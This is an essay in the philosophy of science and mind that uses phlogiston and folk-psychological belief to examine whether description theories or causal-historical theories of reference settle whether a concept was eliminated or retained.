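# Does a theory of reference decide whether a concept was eliminated?

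## What it means to eliminate or retain a concept

When scientists replace a theory that turned out to be badly wrong, people sometimes conclude that the things it described never existed. Most chemists now say this about phlogiston, the substance that their eighteenth-century predecessors thought escaped from anything that burned. In other cases, people conclude that the things do exist and that the old theory described them wrongly. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes one verdict right and the other wrong. They have mostly had in mind the beliefs and desires that people ordinarily use to explain one another's behaviour, which would be more startling to eliminate than phlogiston. The American philosopher Stephen Stich has been central to that argument and has changed his mind about it twice.

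The new science does not seem to settle whether the old theory's objects exist, since two people can agree on all its findings and still disagree about that. The history of phlogiston has some examples of this disagreement.

Phlogiston was supposed to be the material of fire. Wood, oil, charcoal, sulphur and metals all contained it, and burning released it, with heat and light. A metal was a compound of phlogiston and an earthy powder called its calx (in today's terms, the metal's oxide). Roasting the metal drove the phlogiston off and left the calx; heating an ore with charcoal, which was rich in phlogiston, put it back and produced shiny metal. Air could take up only so much phlogiston, which explained why a candle in a closed vessel goes out. According to Allchin's *Rekindling Phlogiston*, the theory's great attraction was that a single substance linked burning, smelting and the roasting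 of metals. In Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry, burning and roasting take oxygen out of the air, metals are simple substances, and a calx outweighs the metal it came from because it has gained oxygen. Phlogiston has no role in this account, and the usual verdict is that it never existed.

James St John accepted the new chemistry but not the conclusion that phlogiston didn't exist. In 1788 he translated into English the book in which Lavoisier's circle set out their new chemical names. In the preface he grants that phlogiston gives no weight to metals and that sulphur does not lose it in forming sulphuric acid, but insists on phlogiston's "absolute existence". He held that phlogiston was the matter of heat and light, that it came from the air rather than the burning body, and that it could just as well be called caloric (Lavoisier's name for a fluid of heat) or fire. Boantza and Gal, in *The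 ‘absolute existence’ of phlogiston*, found much the same view in Antoine Fourcroy, one of Lavoisier's close collaborators. Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* lists eight chemists of the period who looked for a compromise or stayed deliberately neutral, and many others who accepted oxygen for questions of weight but kept phlogiston for what we would now call questions of energy.

These are impure examples, because more than a word was at stake. Boantza and Gal argue that the late defenders of phlogiston were protecting a whole conception of what a chemical substance is and how a chemist comes to know one. Later cases are cleaner. In 1864 the chemist Alexander Crum Brown, whom Allchin quotes, wrote that potential energy was without doubt what the early chemists had meant by phlogiston. And there is a small modern dispute in which both sides draw on the same electrochemistry. One chemist,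 Woodstock, had identified phlogiston with a material's chemical potential relative to its oxide, roughly the energy it can give up by oxidising. Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, thought this too complicated and proposed the electron instead. Woodstock, in *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage*, answered with an equation:

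phlogiston = n × F × E

Here n is the number of electrons transferred, F is the Faraday constant (the charge on one mole of electrons) and E is the voltage of the reaction. Two reactions that each transfer one electron can have very different voltages, so they would involve the same amount of Habashi's phlogiston but very different amounts of Woodstock's. A third chemist could accept the equation's right-hand side as a legitimate quantity and still deny that phlogiston exists. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show any of the three to be wrong.

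### Three questions

Part of the trouble is that people tend to confuse three questions. The first is what the world contains, which is a matter for chemistry, physics, psychology and so on. The second is what the old word referred to. The third is the practical question of whether to keep using the word.

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or things in the world it stands for. In Stich's examples from *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), "Queen Elizabeth I" refers to one woman, "Queen Elizabeth II" refers to another, and the predicate "is a sheep" picks out the class of all past, present and future sheep. That class is the predicate's extension, the set of things it is true of. An extension can be empty. If there are no witches, "is a witch" has an empty extension, even though people have been accused of being witches.

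Theoretical terms, such as "phlogiston", get their meaning at least partly from their place in a theory. Nobody could point at a sample of phlogiston, so people learned the word by learning what phlogiston was supposed to do in burning and smelting. Eliminating a concept of this kind means concluding that what speakers took the term to stand for does not exist, whereas retaining it means concluding that the term stands for something that exists but that the theory described wrongly.

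Retention is so common in everyday life that it mostly goes unnoticed. People once thought weight was an intrinsic feature of a body, the same wherever the body was. In fact, weight depends on the gravitational pull on the body, so an astronaut weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth. People concluded that earlier generations had been wrong about weight, not that weight had never existed. So showing that a theory is false does not by itself show that its objects are unreal, and something further has to distinguish weight from phlogiston. Sometimes people retain some of a theory's objects and eliminate others. Astronomers kept the stars but rejected the turning sphere that was once thought to carry them.

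Habashi, Woodstock and the imagined third chemist could list the same contents of the world, down to the electrons, and still disagree about whether phlogiston exists, even though that sounds like a question about what the world contains. One response is to treat it as a question about reference, so that finding out what "phlogiston" referred to, if anything, would settle whether phlogiston exists. Whether this is legitimate is one of the main points in dispute.

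The practical question is easier to separate from the other two. Allchin helped to bring phlogiston back into a high-school chemistry course, in a unit of seven or eight days on metals. The students watched aluminium turn iron ore into molten iron, and their teachers told them that an inflammable, metal-making substance called phlogiston had passed from the aluminium to the ore. The students had already discussed oxygen's role in burning. Someone can think this is excellent teaching and still hold that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. A word can also drop out of science although the things it refers to are real. Science has little use for the category of furniture, but chairs exist. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, similarly distinguish the claim that a mature psychology will not mention beliefs from the claim that beliefs do not exist. They remark that explicit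 arguments from the first claim to the second are not easy to find.

### Folk psychology as a theory

People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want. For example, they say that Henry VIII ended his first marriage because he wanted a son to succeed him, or that Anna has gone to the peephole because she thinks someone is at the door. Philosophers call this everyday account folk psychology, and many regard it as a theory, with "belief" and "desire" among its theoretical terms. If they are right, it could in principle be abandoned as false, as the phlogiston theory was. Eliminativism is the thesis that beliefs and desires, like phlogiston, do not exist.

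Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that folk psychology is a theory. Explanations presuppose laws, at least rough ones, and the laws behind everyday explanations are not hard to write down. If someone fears that p, then she desires that not-p. If she believes that p, and also believes that if p then q, then she believes that q, unless she is confused or distracted. Churchland points out that these laws have the same structure as those of physics. Filling in "has a mass of m" with a number gives a definite predicate, and the laws of physics relate such predicates arithmetically; for example, a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. Filling in "believes that p" with a proposition also gives a definite predicate, but the laws of folk psychology relate these predicates logically. Churchland also holds that a theoretical term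 gets its whole meaning from the network of laws in which it figures, which is a stronger claim than the definition above requires.

Most people find this odd at first, because nobody remembers learning a theory of belief and we seem to know our own beliefs without theorising. Stich and Ravenscroft trace the standard reply to a story that the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956. In the story, our ancestors' language can describe only public objects and their behaviour. A genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent, and suggests that inner episodes, something like silent speech, lie behind what they do. The others learn to explain each other this way, and then apply the theory to themselves. At first they do this by watching their own behaviour, but they learn to do without it because Jones applauds their self-reports when the behavioural evidence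 fits and frowns when it does not. They end up talking about their thoughts exactly as we do, but they are still using the terms of Jones's theory, which might be wrong. The story only has to be possible to show that the ease with which we report our beliefs does not guarantee that we have any. Some object that ordinary people cannot state this theory, but cognitive scientists often explain a skill by rules that people follow without being able to state them, as speakers are thought to follow the rules of grammar.

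Some philosophers still deny that folk psychology is a theory, or at least one that evidence could overturn. One reason is that it seems to describe how a rational person ought to think, and people's failure to meet an ideal doesn't refute it. Churchland replies that the logical relations in folk psychology's laws are no more normative than the arithmetical relations in the gas law. He adds that we happen to value most of the patterns it describes, but not all of them. One such pattern is that people are usually shattered to learn that their dearest wish has failed. Other critics say that we talk about beliefs and desires mainly to warn, promise, congratulate and so on. Eliminativists typically concede this but reply that we also use such talk to explain behaviour, and that the explanations are bad. I find it hard to see what more the objection could show, since people can use a vocabulary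 in many ways and still make false claims in one of them.

Stich and Ravenscroft raise a different worry, that the name "folk psychology" covers several things. On what they call an external reading, it is a set of statements, either the platitudes about the mind that nearly everyone accepts or a tidier set of principles from which those platitudes follow. On an internal reading, it is whatever mechanism in people's heads lets them predict and explain behaviour. The difference matters because a mechanism, unlike a statement, may be neither true nor false. It might consist entirely of instructions, like those for tying one's shoes, which can work badly without making any false claim. Or it might be a neural network whose stored information has no single sensible translation into sentences. In either case, an eliminativist who had the mechanism in mind could not start from the premise that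 folk psychology is false.

Simulation theory, a rival account of the mechanism, goes further by dispensing with a stored theory of the mind. Its defenders, among them Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, suggest that we predict what other people will do by imagining their beliefs and desires, feeding these into our own decision-making and seeing what we would decide. Stich once thought that simulation theory, if true, would refute eliminativism. Ravenscroft helped persuade him otherwise, because people would still accept the platitudes, which would still add up to a theory, and that theory could be seriously mistaken.

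So the external reading is enough to raise the question about reference. But there may be several equally simple ways to systematise the platitudes, and Stich and Ravenscroft point out that the eliminativist then has no single target. If the rival versions differ on what beliefs are like, they will also differ on what would count as finding one.

A similar problem could arise for an artificial agent whose goal refers to objects in its model of the world. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, is there a fact about what the old goal referred to, or does someone have to choose? Writers on AI call this situation an ontological crisis.

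Stich took three successive positions on whether a theory of reference decides if beliefs and desires exist. At first he thought the answer depended on which theory of reference is correct. By 1991 he thought that no theory of reference is correct for words embedded in seriously mistaken theories, so "Do beliefs exist?" may have no determinate answer. Then, in *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) argued that a theory of reference cannot establish what exists without a further step that its users had never defended.

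## Description theories and the case for elimination

The case for elimination is easiest to make on a description theory of reference. On this kind of theory, a term refers to whatever satisfies all, most or the most heavily weighted of the claims made by the theory it belongs to. If nothing satisfies them, the term refers to nothing. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, had the basic idea, Rudolf Carnap developed it, and David Lewis worked it out in full. Philosophers often call it the Ramsey-Carnap-Lewis account of theoretical terms.

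### How a theory can define its own terms

Lewis (1972) explains the method in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with a murder in a country house. A detective announces to everyone there that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before and the detective never defines them, but everyone can follow the story. Starting with "There are three people such that..." would have made little difference. Suppose the audience then learns that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum. If the story is not even close to true of anyone, they have to conclude that "X" names nobody.

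The same procedure works for a scientific theory:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], in which t₁ to tₙ are its new terms. People already understood all the other words.
2. Replace each new term with a variable. This gives T[x₁, …, xₙ], a description with blanks in it.
3. Put "there are things x₁ to xₙ such that" at the front. The result, known as the Ramsey sentence, is the claim that something or other fills the blanks.
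4. Let each term name whatever uniquely fills its place.

For a theory with a single new term F, the definition is

F = (ιx) T(x)

which reads "F is the x such that T(x)". For several new terms, the definition of the first one is

t₁ = ιy₁ ∃y₂ … ∃yₙ ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (T[x₁, …, xₙ] ↔ (x₁ = y₁ & … & xₙ = yₙ))

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all" and ↔ means "if and only if". In words, t₁ is the first member of the only sequence of things that fits the description. Lewis holds that the terms name nothing if no sequence fits or more than one does.

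The terms are defined together, so explaining one new term partly by means of another is not viciously circular. But some of the words must have meanings of their own. If every word became a variable, the description would be only "some things are somehow related", which fits far too many things.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, uses the example of "atom". Suppose three assumptions define the word: atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, each element has its own species of atom, and atoms of different species combine in simple whole-number ratios. Atoms are then whatever fits all three assumptions. "There are two atoms in molecules of hydrogen gas" becomes shorthand for "There are things that fit all three assumptions, and molecules of hydrogen gas contain two of them."

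A theory that supplies its own definitions can still be false, because the definitions only settle what to call the things that fit its description, if there are any. If exactly one kind of thing fits the three assumptions, that kind is by definition the atom, but the definition does not guarantee that anything fits them. Chemists might have found that the smallest separable parts of an element were of several kinds, or that they did not combine in simple ratios.

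For the same reason, a word can keep its meaning after people stop believing the theory. Chemists no longer explain a dying flame by saying that phlogiston has saturated the air. According to Papineau, this is because they changed their beliefs about air and burning, not because they redefined "phlogiston". They still need the old definition when they deny that phlogiston exists, since otherwise it would be unclear what they were denying. Eliminativists likewise need the old definition of "belief" when they deny that beliefs exist.

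Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives "phlogiston" as an example of a word whose theory nothing satisfies. He writes that we say without hesitation that there is no such thing, and asks, "What else could we possibly say?" A century earlier, Crum Brown had identified phlogiston with potential energy. Lewis's reason for not making such an identification is that the phlogiston theory comes nowhere near being true of anything. Whether phlogiston was eliminated therefore depends largely on how near to true a theory must be for its terms to refer.

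### The eliminativist argument

Lewis proposed to treat everyday talk about the mind in the same way. On his account, we collect all the platitudes about how mental states relate to one another, to perception and to behavior, and define belief, pain and the rest as whatever states stand in those relations. Lewis thought that mental words mean what they would mean if someone had invented folk psychology, as Jones does in Sellars's story, though he did not think anyone had. On this view, unless most of the platitudes are true, there are no such things as pain and belief. And because mental terms share a single definition, either all of them refer or none do.

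Lewis expected neuroscience to discover which states fit the platitudes and so to reveal what beliefs are. Churchland, who had a similar view of theoretical terms, thought it more likely that nothing would fit. He complains that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, learning or how people catch a ball on the run. He adds that it has hardly improved since Sophocles and that its main change has been to cover less, since people once used moods to explain the wind and the sea as well. He also argues that it does not connect with the sciences, from particle physics to neuroscience, that now fit together into a single account of human beings. The list of unexplained phenomena is probably the weakest of these complaints, because a theory can leave a great deal unexplained without being wrong about the rest. Churchland grants that such failures do not yet show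 that folk psychology is false, and concludes only that it is a serious candidate for elimination.

Stich's 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, raised a similar prospect with a different argument. He argued that what counts as believing a given thing is vague and varies with the context and with who is describing the believer. A science of the mind would therefore do better to classify mental states in some other way. On its own, this argument supports only the weaker claim that a mature psychology will not mention beliefs.

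To get from any of this to the claim that beliefs do not exist, an eliminativist needs something like the following argument:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms of folk psychology.
2. Much of what folk psychology claims about beliefs and desires is false, so much that nothing comes close to satisfying its claims.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever satisfies, or comes close enough to satisfying, the claims of its theory. If nothing does, it refers to nothing.
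4. So "belief" and "desire" refer to nothing.
5. So there are no beliefs or desires.

Eliminativists typically argue at length for the first two claims and then announce the conclusion. Stich and Ravenscroft, for instance, summarise their position as the view that folk psychology is radically false "and hence" beliefs do not exist. The description theory, which is the third claim in the list, is what would justify the "hence". Stich noticed in 1991 that people with eliminativist sympathies tend to write as though they accepted some version of it but are rarely explicit about doing so. (Bishop and Stich later questioned the move from "refers to nothing" to "does not exist" as well.)

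Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, finds the same assumption in Churchland's argument. Without it, "belief" could still refer to something even if folk psychology were radically false, because the word's history might connect it to real states that people have always misdescribed. Pinder also points out that Churchland does not need a strict version of the description theory, on which a term refers only if every claim of its theory is true. Churchland says that folk psychology is *radically* false, which leaves room for beliefs to exist if something satisfies its laws well enough.

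### A belief that does its own work

It is hard to assess whether folk psychology is "radically false" when the charges against it are as general as Churchland's. William Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) make a much more specific charge in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They take from Stich's 1983 book the idea of propositional modularity, which attributes three features to beliefs and similar states. First, these states are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one without changing the others. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, they have meanings, which psychological generalisations can mention. Third, they are causes, so a particular belief can help to produce an action or another belief.

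Their main example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler has told him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He might have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which beliefs he used. One of them could have led to the conclusion while the other stayed in his memory unused.

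Many psychological models of memory fit this description. In a typical one, each remembered proposition has its own node in a diagram, and a modeller can delete a node without disturbing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues contrast these with certain connectionist models, which are networks of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. They trained one such network, Network A, on sixteen statements about dogs, cats and fish, some true ("Dogs have fur") and some false ("Fish have legs"). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two statements it was not trained on.

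Every connection in Network A helps to encode many statements, and every answer depends on many connections, so no part of the network stores the information that dogs have fur. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra statement. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur contributed to one of the network's answers. So if human memory works like this, it makes no sense to ask which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion.

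A network might still contain beliefs in some less obvious form. One suggestion is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that statement. But such a pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without often thinking about it. Another suggestion is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions last but are not separate from one another, so one cannot be active while another is idle.

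They claim only that if models like Network A are right, there are no beliefs. They do not claim that human memory is like Network A, so critics do not challenge their thesis by objecting that such a small network is a poor model of human memory.

Other critics question whether common sense makes any claims about how the mind stores information. Bogdan (2015) denies that it involves a definite architecture of the mind, and regards it as a practice of using and sharing information about other people. A philosopher who thinks that having beliefs is just behaving in the right way could likewise say that nothing inside Clouseau's head bears on whether he has them. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, warns that a science can fail to support a common-sense view without refuting it. Quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday view of middle-sized objects, but nobody infers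 that there are no tables or chairs. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that connectionism has no use for beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues, however, argue that connectionism conflicts with common sense, and the Clouseau example is their evidence. Most people do seem to think there is an answer to why Clouseau concluded that the butler was lying.

The philosopher Andy Clark agreed that there must be an answer, but thought that finding it did not require finding a separate state for each belief. As Stich reports his proposal, a belief causes an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed that there had been a crash, but she would still have dialled if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So her belief about the crash was a cause and her belief about cats was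 not, even if the two are thoroughly mixed together in her brain.

Stich answers with the Clouseau example again. Suppose that the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion, and the belief about the hotel played no part. If he had lacked the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Such cases are not unusual, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

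Philosophers know this problem from other kinds of causes. If two stones fly at a window and the first breaks it, the first stone is the cause even though the window would have broken without it. With stones, we can drop the simple test and follow each stone's path to see which arrived first. Repairing Clark's proposal would require some equivalent of those paths inside the network, and it is hard to see what that would be if no part of the network belongs to one belief more than to another.

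Even a successful repair would leave the two sides disagreeing about what something must be like to count as a belief. Clark rejects propositional modularity as a whole, but he keeps the requirement that individual beliefs can be causes. He adds that a true believer must have a conscious mental life and grasp the concepts that figure in her beliefs. In *Dealing in Futures*, he expects science to adopt new kinds of representation for explaining the mind, but denies that this is an argument against folk psychology. The description theory does not determine which side's requirements to use.

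### How much of the theory has to be true?

The most demanding description theory would require every claim to be true. As Stich points out, eliminativism then becomes trivial, because nobody ever thought that folk psychology was right about everything. Every theory we now accept probably contains at least a few false claims, so on this view probably nothing that our theories describe exists. Stich calls this "pan-eliminativism" and regards it as mad.

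Lewis saw that "Y" should still name Peacock if the detective's story is wrong only in saying that Y went to the attic at 11.17 instead of 11.37. The terms should therefore name whatever best fits the theory, provided it fits well enough. For folk psychology, Lewis suggests defining the terms by "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of" the platitudes. With five platitudes, a state qualifies if it satisfies any three of them.

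"Most" is an improvement on "all", but Papineau objects that more than half is an arbitrary place to draw the line, that nobody knows how to count a theory's claims, and that some claims surely matter more than others. He suggests giving each candidate a score, with more important claims counting for more, and requiring the score to be reasonably high. He thinks the vagueness of "reasonably high" is usually harmless.

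Habashi proposed that phlogiston is the electron, or more precisely the electrons that a substance gives up when it oxidises. The example below scores this proposal against five claims of the phlogiston theory. The scores and weights are illustrative, and no chemist or philosopher has proposed them.

| Claim about phlogiston | True of these electrons? | Score, equal weights | Score, last two claims doubled |
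|---|---|---|---|
| A metal gives it up when it turns into a calx | Yes | 1 out of 1 | 1 out of 1 |
| Charcoal passes it to an ore, which becomes metal | Yes | 1 out of 1 | 1 out of 1 |
| Burning fuel gives it up | Yes | 1 out of 1 | 1 out of 1 |
| A metal is a compound of it and the calx | No | 0 out of 1 | 0 out of 2 |
| It is the material of fire | No | 0 out of 1 | 0 out of 2 |
| Total | | 3 out of 5 (60%) | 3 out of 7 (43%) |

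Suppose that the claims have equal weight and that a referent must satisfy more than half of them. The electrons satisfy 60%, so "phlogiston" refers to them, and eighteenth-century chemists were studying electrons without knowing much about them. If the threshold is 80%, the electrons fail, and unless some other candidate meets it, phlogiston does not exist.

The weights matter as much as the threshold. Someone might think that the last two claims should count double because they concern what phlogiston is, while the others only concern where it goes. The electrons' score then drops to 43%, which is too low for either threshold. The wording of the claims also matters. If we combine the first and third into one claim, that burning and roasting both release phlogiston, the electrons satisfy two claims out of four, which is no longer more than half. A material's chemical potential, the other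 modern candidate for phlogiston, might also satisfy the same three claims as the electrons, and Lewis holds that when two candidates tie for nearest, the word names neither.

None of these changes involves new chemistry. Perhaps the way people use the word could settle the matter. Lewis takes this approach to the related question of whether a theory is false if two different sets of things satisfy it equally well. He treats this as an empirical question about language, and would answer it by finding out what speakers would say if they learned that this had happened. If they could not decide, competing definitions would be proposals for filling a gap in our conventions. The same could be true of the threshold for phlogiston.

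Churchland shows that a threshold low enough to retain nearly everything would also retain phlogiston. A defender of phlogiston could treat "being highly phlogisticated" as a state with certain typical causes and effects, note that many different materials can be in it, and promise to correct the remaining errors later. The same defence would save the four spirits of alchemy and the four humours of medieval medicine.

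The same choice arises for beliefs. If the brain stores information as Network A does, Clouseau still has states that carry the information that the hotel is closed and help to produce what he says and does. But he has no separate state for that piece of information. If separateness has a large weight in the definition of belief, he has no beliefs. If it has a small weight, he has beliefs, and people were wrong to think they were separate.

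Ramsey and colleagues knew of no plausible general account of when to eliminate and when to retain. They suggested asking whether the objects of the new theory seem "deeply and fundamentally different" from those of the old one, and accepted that the answer would be a judgement call. William Lycan instead rejected the description theory. He was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense account of belief without denying that beliefs exist.

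## Causal and mixed theories and the case for retention

Lycan rejected the description theory in favour of a causal-historical theory of reference, which he took from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. On such a theory, a word refers to whatever people first attached it to, and later speakers inherit that reference even if most of their beliefs about the thing are false. Saul Kripke had developed the idea for proper names, and Putnam applied it to words for natural kinds, such as "water", "gold" and "tiger".

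### How a word keeps its reference

A word's history begins when someone attaches it to something, as when parents name a baby or someone holds up a piece of yellow metal and decides to call that sort of stuff "gold". People who were there pass the word on to others, who pass it on in turn. *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* (Raatikainen 2007) stresses that later speakers need only belong to this chain and intend to go on using the word for the same thing. They may have forgotten who taught them the word, and they may be unable to pick out the thing it refers to.

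Speakers usually associate some description with a word. But Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) write in *Against Arguments from Reference* that once the word is in circulation, the description does not help determine what the word refers to, and the referent may not fit the description at all.

Kripke's best-known argument for this concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which means roughly that no consistent, usable set of axioms is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers. Many people know nothing else about him. Kripke asks us to imagine that Gödel did not prove the theorem. A man called Schmidt did the work, and his friend Gödel somehow got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Whom do people refer to when they say "Gödel"? The only description they have is "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic",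 and the man who fits it is Schmidt. So the description theory implies that they have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke finds this plainly wrong. They have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to Gödel. (Most philosophers have agreed with Kripke about this case, although surveys suggest that many other people do not.)

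Words for kinds seem to behave the same way. The philosopher of science Kitcher (1982) points out in *Genes* that someone who thought tigers were spotted, plant-eating relatives of the dog could still use "tiger" to refer to tigers. Kitcher admits he cannot tell a weasel from a stoat, but he can still refer to weasels because other English speakers know the difference.

Philosophers of science had a further reason to welcome the causal-historical theory. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron turned out to be false. If "electron" had referred only to things that fitted that description, Bohr would have been talking about nothing. Most past theories contain errors of this sort, and present ones probably do too. Putnam warns that we might then have to conclude that no theoretical term in today's science refers to anything (quoted at the head of Cummiskey's *Reference Failure and Scientific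 Realism*, 1992). The causal-historical theory avoids this conclusion because it allows Bohr and today's physicists to have different beliefs about the same particles.

### Lycan's argument

Lycan applies the theory to the word "belief". The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. "Belief" refers to whatever kind of thing stands at the other end of the causal chain behind our use of the word.
2. This is probably some kind of inner state that carries information.
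3. So "belief" refers to states of that kind, even if they have only a few of the features that folk psychology gives them.
4. So beliefs exist.

Bishop and Stich quote Lycan's claim that the word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". A mature psychology will identify that kind, as chemistry discovered what water is. People had referred to water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen.

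If Lycan is right about reference, the eliminativist's argument fails even if all the complaints about folk psychology are correct. If Clouseau's memory works like Network A, Lycan could reply that people were wrong to think beliefs were separate.

Lycan can block the eliminativist's argument just by showing that the description theory is false of "belief". To show that beliefs exist, he also has to show that the causal chain behind the word leads back to a single kind of inner state, and it is not obvious that it does. The chain may lead to several kinds of state that have little in common. Or it may lead to a person's whole store of information, in which case it is unclear what "Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed" would refer to. Bishop and Stich also object to the step from the third claim to the fourth.

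### Does phlogiston exist after all?

The usual objection to the causal-historical theory is that it counts too many concepts as retained. Eighteenth-century chemists were in contact with something real when they watched things burn, so the theory seems to allow that they were referring to it. Stich remarks that if Lycan is right, nothing obvious stops us from saying that phlogiston is real, that its modern name is oxygen, and that the early chemists simply had many false beliefs about it. Papineau has the same worry, but thinks the theory would make "phlogiston" refer to de-oxygenated gas. He adds that it would make "spirit possession" refer to psychological disturbance, so spirit possession would turn out to be real.

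Stich and Papineau object to the same theory but disagree about what it implies. Suppose a candle burns under a glass jar until it has used up much of the oxygen and goes out, leaving a gas that no longer supports a flame. A phlogiston chemist would have said that the candle had filled the air with phlogiston. The word "phlogiston" refers to oxygen if it refers to whatever in the air makes burning possible, but to de-oxygenated gas if it refers to whatever fills the jar at the end and puts the flame out. The wax and the heat also helped to cause what the chemist saw, as did the potential energy favoured by Crum Brown and the electrons favoured by Habashi. All of these are causally connected to the chemist's use of the word, so the causal connection alone does not single one out.

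A similar problem arises even when it is clear which object a person is naming. Someone who points at a tiger and introduces the word "tiger" is also pointing at a cat, a mammal and a four-legged animal, and perhaps at a Siberian tiger. A theory of reference must explain why the word refers to tigers rather than to mammals. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker could have named the animal as a tiger or as a mammal. Kitcher answers that the speaker would refuse to call a horse a "tiger", and that the word refers to the kind that best fits all such dispositions. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend the causal-historical theory, concede that whoever introduces a word must have some general category in mind, such as "animal". Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the Pure Causal-Historical Theory of Reference Fixing for Natural Kind Terms*, still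 holds that causal relations can fix reference by themselves, but many philosophers have concluded that descriptions must also play some part.

Putnam did not accept that "phlogiston" refers to oxygen. He thought we should give past scientists the benefit of the doubt and let them reformulate their mistaken descriptions, as long as the reformulation is reasonable. Bohr's description of the electron could be reformulated in this way, and he later did so. Making the description of phlogiston fit oxygen would take an unreasonable amount of reformulation. Hao objects in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that Putnam never explains what makes a reformulation reasonable. Description theorists have much the same difficulty in deciding how much of a theory has to be true.

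Raatikainen has a better reply, that the objection attacks a caricature. In Kripke's theory, the causal chain connects speakers with one another, but it doesn't have to connect the first speaker with the thing named, because Kripke allows people to introduce a name by description alone. "Jack the Ripper", for instance, can mean roughly "whoever committed all or most of these murders". If each murder turned out to have a different killer, Jack the Ripper would not have existed. Nobody had a sample of phlogiston to point at either, so chemists introduced the word by a description, roughly "the substance emitted in combustion". No substance fits that description, so the word referred to nothing from the start, and it still referred to nothing when later speakers learned it.

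This rescues the causal-historical theory but creates a problem for Lycan. Nobody could point at a belief or at phlogiston. In Sellars's story, Jones introduces talk of inner episodes by describing what they are like and what they do. If "belief" began this way, and nothing comes close to fitting the original description, then "belief" is as empty as "phlogiston". Lycan might answer that people have always been in contact with beliefs, since beliefs cause the behaviour people see. But oxygen helped cause the flames chemists saw, so Lycan would have to explain why causal contact is enough for "belief" to refer but not for "phlogiston".

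The objection also assumes that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Not everyone agrees. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that we can regard some of the central terms of the phlogiston theory as referring. Someone who agreed could accept that the causal-historical theory retains phlogiston, but they would still have to decide what "phlogiston" refers to.

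### Words that came before the things

Papineau has another objection. Physicists introduced "neutrino" and "quark" for particles that they thought must exist to play a certain role in a theory. They had not yet detected either particle, so they had nothing to attach the words to.

The neutrino is a debatable example. In beta decay, a type of radioactive decay, a nucleus gives off an electron and some energy seems to go missing. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried it away. Physicists had already studied beta decay in many experiments, so Hao thinks they may have had an effect they could attach the word "neutrino" to after all. The quark is a clearer case, because Murray Gell-Mann had no particular experimental result in mind when he proposed quarks in 1964.

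Raatikainen's reply applies here too, since a description is enough to introduce a word. Hao adds an account of what happens afterwards. In 1964 "quark" referred to whatever fitted Gell-Mann's description, if anything did. Later in the decade, experiments connected the theory with observable effects, and physicists could apply the word to the particles that caused them. From then on they could revise Gell-Mann's description without changing what "quark" referred to. If Hao is right, the description theory can be true of a word when it is introduced, and the causal-historical theory can become true of it later.

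### Kitcher's mixed theory

When Stich first wrote about Lycan's argument, with Ramsey and Garon, they suggested that the right theory must set stricter conditions for reference than Lycan's and looser ones than a naive description theory. Stich soon decided that this was a mistake. But Kitcher (1978), in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change*, had already proposed a theory that combines causal links with descriptions and allows the same word to refer to different things on different occasions.

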